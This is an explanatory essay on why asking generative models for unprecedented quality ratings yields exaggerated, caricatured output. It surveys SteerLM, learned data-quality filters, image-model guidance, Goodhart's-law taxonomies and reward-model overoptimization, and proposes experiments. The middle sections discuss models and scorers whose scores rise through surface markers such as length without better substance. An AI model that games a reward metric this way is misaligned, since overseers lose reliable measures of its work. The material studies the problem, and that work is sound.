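The word "Excellent" worked better than a meaningless token that marked the same fifth of the summaries, presumably because the model had already learned something about the word's meaning before this training. Free-form praise changed neither the rating nor the length by much, and GPT-4 judged the resulting summaries no better than the starting model's. Abadal Lloret and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's comments were too inconsistent to learn from, since they sometimes contradicted each other about the same summary.

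Asking for "Excellent" also made the summaries 48 per cent longer. It is unclear whether the extra length was padding. GPT-4 never compared these summaries directly with the starting model's, but it rated them equal to PPO's, which were even longer, so its ratings did not depend on length alone.

The standard for "Excellent" also rose as the model improved during training, because the label always went to the top fifth of the current model's summaries. This let the model surpass the quality of its first summaries without anyone requesting a label beyond the scale.

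These labels were used in training, unlike a claim of genius typed into an ordinary chatbot. To test such claims, an experimenter could ask the same questions under four prompts, which describe the answerer neutrally, as a competent expert, as a prize-winner, and as a writer of unprecedented ability. Only the last prompt describes a level of quality outside the training range, the kind of request that Nardo expected to produce fiction. The neutral description should be as long as the others. The experimenter should score accuracy, length and style separately, since a prompt could easily make replies longer and more technical without making them more accurate.

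### Ornate language and its judges

The nearest thing to ornament among SteerLM's labels is complexity. It proved much harder to exaggerate than length. Turning up the complexity label raised the reading grade from 8.5 to 9.1, while turning up verbosity multiplied length by 2.7. The reading grade is

0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59,

so the whole increase could come from one extra syllable in every 19 words. The formula would also miss much of what readers call ornate. A string of short, strained metaphors can have a low reading grade.

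One result from Wang and colleagues does resemble a caricature of expertise. When they left out the correctness label and still asked for 4 on the other scales, the replies' reading grade rose from 8.7 to 9.0, but GPT-4 gave them a lower MT Bench score, 6.92 instead of 7.54. They warn that a model can learn to sound sophisticated without getting its facts right. The evidence for that explanation is mixed, because the TruthfulQA score fell by only 0.014, less than when they left out the verbosity label.

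In the 2023 SteerLM study, human volunteers, if anything, favoured long replies more than the model judge did. GPT-4 scored a reinforcement-learning model at 7.21 and Llama 2 Chat at 6.86, while the volunteers liked the two about equally, and Llama 2 Chat's replies were 62 per cent longer. This complicates the reputation model judges have for favouring long text. AlpacaEval corrects for length, and Abadal Lloret and colleagues kept overlong samples out of training partly because GPT-4 prefers longer replies.

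The volunteers had studied computing or related subjects and were ranking helpfulness, so their choices are weak evidence of how editors or novelists would judge a story. A fair comparison would give expert readers and model judges the same passages in plain and ornate versions, with the events and facts unchanged. If the model judges preferred the ornate versions more often than the experts did, they would be rewarding the surface marker. This matters for training as well as testing, because a model trained on a judge's quality labels learns that judge's preferences.

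### A rating above the top of the scale

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that asks a text model for a higher quality rating than any in its training data. An experimenter could take an existing dataset such as HelpSteer2, remove every reply with a helpfulness rating above 3, train a model on the rest with the ratings as labels, and then ask it for a 4. A second model, trained on all the replies, would show what the same request produces when the model has seen replies rated 4.

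Both models would answer the same new prompts at targets of 2, 3 and 4, and the first model also at 5 and 8, with no guidance. Verbosity and complexity would stay at their averages in one set of runs and be absent from the labels in another. The form of the label also matters, because a model that receives the rating as a digit in the text has already learned from other text that 4 is more than 3, while a model that receives a scaled number has only the trend from 0 to 3.

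Experts would grade the replies without knowing the target or the model, and check facts against prepared answers. A program would count words, syllables, adjectives, figures of speech and repeated phrases. The withheld replies are the natural standard of comparison:

- If the replies to a target of 4 match the withheld ones in correctness, the model has extended the trend successfully.
- If they match its replies to a target of 3, the higher request had no effect.
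- If they are longer or more ornate than even the withheld replies, but no more correct than its replies to a target of 3, they are caricature.

The experiment would need many prompts, because changes in substance are harder to detect than changes in markers. With the usual standards (a 5 per cent significance level and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect), detecting a rise in correct replies from 70 to 75 per cent takes about 1,250 replies at each target. If lengths vary as they do in HelpSteer, detecting a 20 per cent increase in length takes only about 290. With 300 replies at each target, researchers could therefore detect the increase in length, miss a real gain in correctness, and wrongly report a caricature.

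## Which explanation fits which case

Extreme requests have produced garish pictures, missing birds, repetitive text and, in some cases, better work. Goodhart's law, which people often use to explain the bad results, covers several mechanisms, and some of the failures don't involve it.

### The varieties of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a metric can stop tracking a goal. Here the goal is substance and the metric is the quality label.

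- Regressional: the metric equals the goal plus noise, so choosing items with a high metric also chooses items with a lot of noise. An answer with a top rating is probably good, but it probably also had a generous rater.
- Extremal: the metric tracks the goal over ordinary values and stops doing so at extreme ones. Somebody may have fitted too simple a formula to ordinary cases, or the relation itself may change, as when a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for.
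- Causal: somebody raises the metric by a route that leaves the goal unchanged. A teacher who alters the grades has not taught anyone anything.
- Adversarial: another agent exploits the metric for its own ends. In a story from colonial India that may not be true, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them.

The regressional and extremal varieties need only selection. Conditioning is a kind of selection, so it can produce both on its own. A perfect model asked for an 8 returns a typical item rated 8, without searching for ways to raise the rating. The causal variety needs somebody to intervene, and the adversarial variety needs a second agent.

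Amplification is harder to classify, but it is close to an intervention. It changes a picture while the program is making it and strengthens whatever distinguishes highly rated pictures, even where those features would not have occurred together in a real picture. Pushing directly for a higher score is clearly an intervention, and it drew grids across pictures when Abud and colleagues tried it.

The varieties can be hard to tell apart in practice. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, where informative answers tend to be both long and good. A scorer may then learn to reward length, and selecting the answers it rates highly gives longer answers that are no better. This is a causal failure, but the paper predicts that it will look much like a regressional one in experiments. The paper sets adversarial failures aside because the models it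 studied were too weak to manipulate a scorer. With quality labels, however, people could manipulate the scores before training starts. If photographers oversaturate their sunsets to win votes, the exaggeration is already in the data, and a model that fits the data accurately will copy it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) likens regressional failure to interpolation and extremal failure to extrapolation. It treats regressional failure as the easiest to fix, because the user can apply Bayes' rule to work out how much to discount a high score. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that Goodhart's original law was about regressional failure. The doubt is reasonable, because noise in a rating means that high-scoring outputs tend to be worse than their scores suggest, but it does not by itself make a higher target give worse results than a lower one.

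The important distinction for caricature is between substance that stops improving and substance that gets worse. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) draw the same distinction in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In their weak version of the law, pushing the metric too far is useless for the goal, while in the strong version it is harmful. They prove that which one occurs depends on how often the metric and the goal differ by a very large amount.

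### A score made of substance and a marker

A small calculation shows when a higher target produces caricature. Let each item's score be

s = q + m,

where q is its substance and m is the amount of some surface marker. Let q and m be independent, each following a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Among items with the score t, substance and marker each average t/2, because nothing distinguishes them. A target of 6 gives 3 units of each and a target of 10 gives 5, so there is no caricature. A user who took a score of 6 to mean six units of substance would be disappointed, but would still get more by asking for 6 than for 4.

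Now suppose substance cannot exceed 2, since a hand cannot be more than correctly drawn. The marker must then account for at least 4 units of a score of 6, and at least 8 units of a score of 10. As the target rises, substance slowly approaches its limit and the marker grows almost as fast as the target.

If we next remove the ceiling and give the marker a variance of 4, the marker supplies 4/(1 + 4), or four fifths, of any score. Substance supplies the remaining fifth, so it still rises in proportion to the target score.

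In a final version, both variances are 1 again, except that one item in 100 has a marker with a standard deviation of 10. These rare items might be pictures that a crowd of fans voted up. Each cell in the table gives the average substance, then the average marker.

| Target score | Equal variances | Substance capped at 2 | Marker variance 4 | One wild rating in 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
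| 2 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 1.11 | 0.40, 1.60 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00, 2.00 | 1.44, 2.56 | 0.80, 3.20 | 1.87, 2.13 |
| 6 | 3.00, 3.00 | 1.68, 4.32 | 1.20, 4.80 | 0.34, 5.66 |
| 10 | 5.00, 5.00 | 1.85, 8.15 | 2.00, 8.00 | 0.10, 9.90 |

These are the outputs of a perfect model, so caricature can occur without any mistake by the network. It requires a scorer that rewards the marker, a marker that can go further than substance can, and a request high enough for that difference to matter. The marker may go further because substance has a ceiling or because extreme markers are much more common than extreme substance. When one rating in 100 is wild, a target of 4 works nearly as well as it would with no wild ratings, but a target of 6 gives less substance than a target of 2.

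One extreme output is weak evidence of which version applies, because the capped version and the version with the wider marker give almost the same mixture at a target of 10. They would differ at a target of 20, where substance would average 4 with the wider marker but stay below 2 with the cap.

Efron proved a general theorem in 1965 that shows how far the examples extend, and *Efron's monotonicity property for measures on ℝ²* (2017) restates it. If substance and marker are independent and the logarithm of the marker's density curves downwards, as it does for a bell curve, then average substance never falls as the target rises. It can still stall, as it can in the capped version. The wild ratings don't meet the theorem's condition, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

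Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what happens as the user asks for a score above an ever higher threshold. Their error term corresponds to the marker here. If very large errors are common enough compared with very large values of substance (a heavy tail), average substance approaches the level it would have with no selection. If large errors become rare fast enough, as they do under a bell curve, average substance grows without limit, provided substance has no ceiling.

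Kwa and colleagues also checked a scorer used to train language models. Its scores for 16,000 generated replies roughly followed a bell curve, which suggests, but does not prove, that its errors are not heavy-tailed. Ratings on a scale that stops at 4 or 10 cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense. For most quality labels, a ceiling on substance therefore seems more likely than heavy-tailed error to cause caricature.

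Both results assume that substance and marker are independent, but commenters on the forum post *When is Goodhart catastrophic* object that real errors depend on the kind of item. In one commenter's example, substance follows a standard bell curve, and the rating is exact for items more than one unit from the average. For ordinary items, those closer to the average, the rating has an error with a variance of 4. Very high scores then come almost entirely from ordinary items with lucky ratings, because exceptional items are much rarer. As the target rises, average substance tends to 1, not 0 as the comment suggests, because the best ordinary items need the least luck. Either way, it stops growing, whereas it would grow indefinitely if every item had the same rating error.

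Dependence can also make substance fall below average, as when added detail fills space that the requested objects needed.

Amplification behaves differently depending on what the program contrasts with the label. Suppose that the rating equals q + m plus a small random error with variance v. Contrasting a high label a with no label concentrates the target density on items whose total is close to a. Contrasting it with a low label b adds a push proportional to

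(a − b)(q + m)/v,

which has no stopping point. With a large enough w, the total goes past a. If substance has a ceiling, the marker has to supply all of the excess. This may be why IQA-Adapter's over-stylised pictures appeared when the researchers used strong negative guidance, although samplers can also overshoot without it.

### Five explanations and how to tell them apart

If the scorer rewards markers, replacing it should change what the model exaggerates. An experimenter could test this by relabelling the same pictures with a second scorer and retraining the model, with the same prompts, target percentile and guidance scale. A scorer that rewards sharp edges should lead to oversharpened pictures, and one that rewards strong colour should lead to oversaturated ones. If the exaggeration stays the same under every scorer, it must have another source, unless the scorers all reward the same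 features.

A ceiling on substance explains why the marker increases more than substance does, but not which marker the model exaggerates, so it works together with the scorer's preferences. An experimenter can test for a ceiling by comparing tasks that leave different amounts of room for better accuracy. A picture of one red apple leaves almost none, while a picture of six objects in stated positions leaves a great deal. If a ceiling is responsible, accuracy on the hard prompts should keep rising with the target after accuracy on the easy ones has stalled. If accuracy stalls at the same target on both, the ceiling isn't the reason.

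Exaggeration that comes from the sampling procedure should appear even with a neutral caption and no quality label. It should shrink when the experimenter lowers the guidance weight w or corrects the guidance update, even if the target stays the same. Changing the scorer should have no effect. Experiments on captions have already confirmed the first two predictions.

A network may also fail because it receives an input it was never trained on. Such failures should begin just above the highest training label, and should begin lower if researchers remove the top labels and retrain. They should also be erratic. The outputs of two networks trained from different random starts should differ more at a requested score of 11 than at 8, and an unfamiliar score should be no more likely to add colour than grey.

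Like the label, a partial output can be unfamiliar to the network, because strong guidance can push a half-finished picture, or the opening of a reply, into a state that was rare in training. This is hard to separate from distortion by the sampler, because lowering w fixes both. Bradley and Nakkiran's calculations show that the sampler can cause distortion by itself, since their samplers missed the target density even with exact predictions.

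The last explanation applies to a model that predicts accurately. Unprecedented ratings may usually come from something other than unprecedented work, and a good model will have learned this. In the example with wild ratings, the 1 per cent of items that are rated wildly make up about 7 per cent of the items that score 4 and about 91 per cent of those that score 6, so a model that returns a mediocre item when asked for a 6 is predicting correctly.

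Text gives the model more information than a bare number does. Hubinger and colleagues point out that "The Definitive Alignment Textbook (with endorsements)" would suit an April Fools' post as well as a real textbook. The model may also account for the chance that a date or web address attached to a document is wrong. The most likely cause of exceptional quality can change over time. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess implied exceptional human players, but by 2022 it implied a computer.

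If this explanation is right, extra evidence should help. Hubinger and colleagues suggest conditioning on the textbook staying online on several days other than April 1, and on detailed technical analysis of it from other sources. For image models, developers could label each picture with the number of voters behind its score. A request for an 8 from 5,000 voters should then give better pictures than a request for an 8 from three. A stronger predictor should also fail this way more often, since it is better at recognising hype, whereas failures caused by network error should become rarer as networks improve.

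### What a learned quality label captures

Developers of language models often filter web text by an automatic quality score, a label that can differ from what people mean by quality. In *The data-quality illusion*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) studied the usual method, in which developers train a classifier to tell a small collection of trusted text from a large collection of web pages. A page's score is the classifier's estimated probability that the page came from the trusted collection, and nobody rates the page itself.

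A perfect classifier would rank pages by the ratio

p(x | trusted) / p(x | web),

which is the same kind of ratio that guidance raises to a power. Suppose that encyclopedia-style articles make up 10 per cent of the trusted collection and 5 per cent of the web, while worked proofs make up 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent. The articles have a ratio of 2 and the proofs a ratio of 10. A strict filter keeps the proofs first, though the trusted collection contains ten times as many articles.

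Nait Saada and colleagues trained small language models on web text filtered with varying strictness. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' scores on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. If the filter worked by finding pages like the trusted ones, the models should also have become better at predicting the trusted text. With most trusted collections, they improved at first as filtering became stricter, then got worse. With two collections, OpenOrca and KnowledgePile, strict filtering could leave a model worse at predicting the trusted text than a model trained on unfiltered pages.

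To find out why, they divided KnowledgePile into tenths by score. As the filter tightened, the models improved on the top-scoring tenth and became sharply worse on the lowest. The filter had therefore exaggerated the trusted text's character by favouring features that set it apart from ordinary web pages over features that were typical of it. The exaggeration was useful in this case, since training a larger model further on the top tenth improved its ARC-Easy score, while training it on the whole collection did not.

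The score also reflected a surface marker. OpenOrca's documents are shorter than typical web pages, so its classifier learned to treat shortness as a sign of quality. Changing the mix of lengths in OpenOrca did not remove this bias, which disappeared only when the researchers chose similarly short web pages for comparison. The classifier based on KnowledgePile had no such bias, so the marker changed with the collection that defined quality, as the scorer explanation predicts. OpenOrca's bias was also the opposite of the familiar preference for long replies.

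Nait Saada and colleagues then proposed a test of whether a score measures quality. Because clean text is easier to learn from, training on it should sometimes make a model better at predicting dirty text than training on the dirty text does. This mostly held when they made text dirtier by shuffling the words of some documents, but the OpenOrca classifier's scores did not fit the pattern. Models trained on pages with middling scores predicted the top 5 per cent of pages better than models trained on the top 5 per cent did. They also predicted the bottom 30 per cent better than models trained on the bottom 30 per cent. Nait Saada and colleagues suggest that the middling pages may be more varied.

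A score that fails this test can still have value, because pages about law might not help a model predict pages about cooking even if both are well written. The researchers used the scores only to select training text and never asked a model to write a page with a high one. But if developers used such a score as a quality label, a request for the top value would roughly mean a request for text that differs as much as possible from ordinary web text in the ways this collection does. With OpenOrca, those differences could include being short.

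### The six cases compared

The table applies the five explanations to the six cases. "Supported" means that researchers changed the relevant factor and the output changed as the explanation predicts. "Possible" means that the explanation fits the case but nobody has distinguished it from the alternatives. The last column refers to a high rating whose most likely cause is something other than good work.

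| Case | Kind of request | Held-out measure | Scorer rewards markers | Ceiling on substance | Sampling distorts | Unfamiliar input | Misleading cause |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong guidance on captions | Amplification | Yes | Ruled out | Possible | Supported | Possible | Ruled out |
| IQA-Adapter | Target near the top of the range, amplified | Yes, but not for the most extreme pictures | Supported | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
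| MIRO | Top of the range, amplified | Yes | Supported | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Pony Diffusion | Top of the range, often amplified | No | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Tasks with a measurable reward | Some targets above the data, some amplified | Yes, the true reward | Mostly ruled out | Possible | Possible | Supported | Possible where luck matters |
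| Language models | Top ratings in unusual combinations; separately, amplification | Yes | Possible | Possible | Supported for steering | Possible | Possible |

MIRO gives the best evidence about the scorer. Its models differed only in the score they learned from. The model that learned from the aesthetic score reached 33 on GenEval, while the others all reached at least 56. The evidence from IQA-Adapter is weaker because the researchers compared the sharp and the saturated pictures by eye.

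A ceiling can't fully explain the MIRO result. Raising the aesthetic target from 0.625 to 1 lowered GenEval from 75 to 68, whereas a ceiling would only have stopped it rising. The model may have learned to associate top scores with loosely captioned LAION pictures, a misleading association that a good predictor would pick up. Dufour and colleagues could test this by ranking the pictures from each source separately. If accuracy then held up at a target of 1, the drop came from the source rather than the request for beauty.

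The unfamiliar-input explanation has direct support only where researchers set numerical targets above the data and could measure the result. When Krishnamoorthy and colleagues removed the best tenth of their training points, the most useful target moved down to the best value that remained. But the reward of Li and colleagues' hopping robot may have fallen at a target still inside the range of the training data, and MIRO's accuracy began to fall well inside that range. A request can therefore become too high before it reaches the edge of the data.

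SteerLM shows little exaggeration, since its TruthfulQA score rose from 0.493 to 0.561 as its replies grew longer. When Zhou and colleagues steered for attributes such as topic, better timing reduced the damage to the text at almost the same strength, which suggests that the steering procedure explains it.

No controlled result separates any of the explanations for Pony Diffusion. One experiment could separate most of them by crossing two scorers with two guidance scales, targets inside and above the training range, and easy and hard prompts, for 16 combinations. If the scorer is responsible, the exaggerated feature should change with the scorer. If sampling is responsible, the guidance scale should have the largest effect. If unfamiliar input is responsible, moving the target out of range should have the largest effect. If there is a ceiling, changing the target should affect accuracy differently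 for easy and hard prompts. Adding a label for the reliability of each rating would double the number of combinations and test whether the model has learned to associate high scores with hype.
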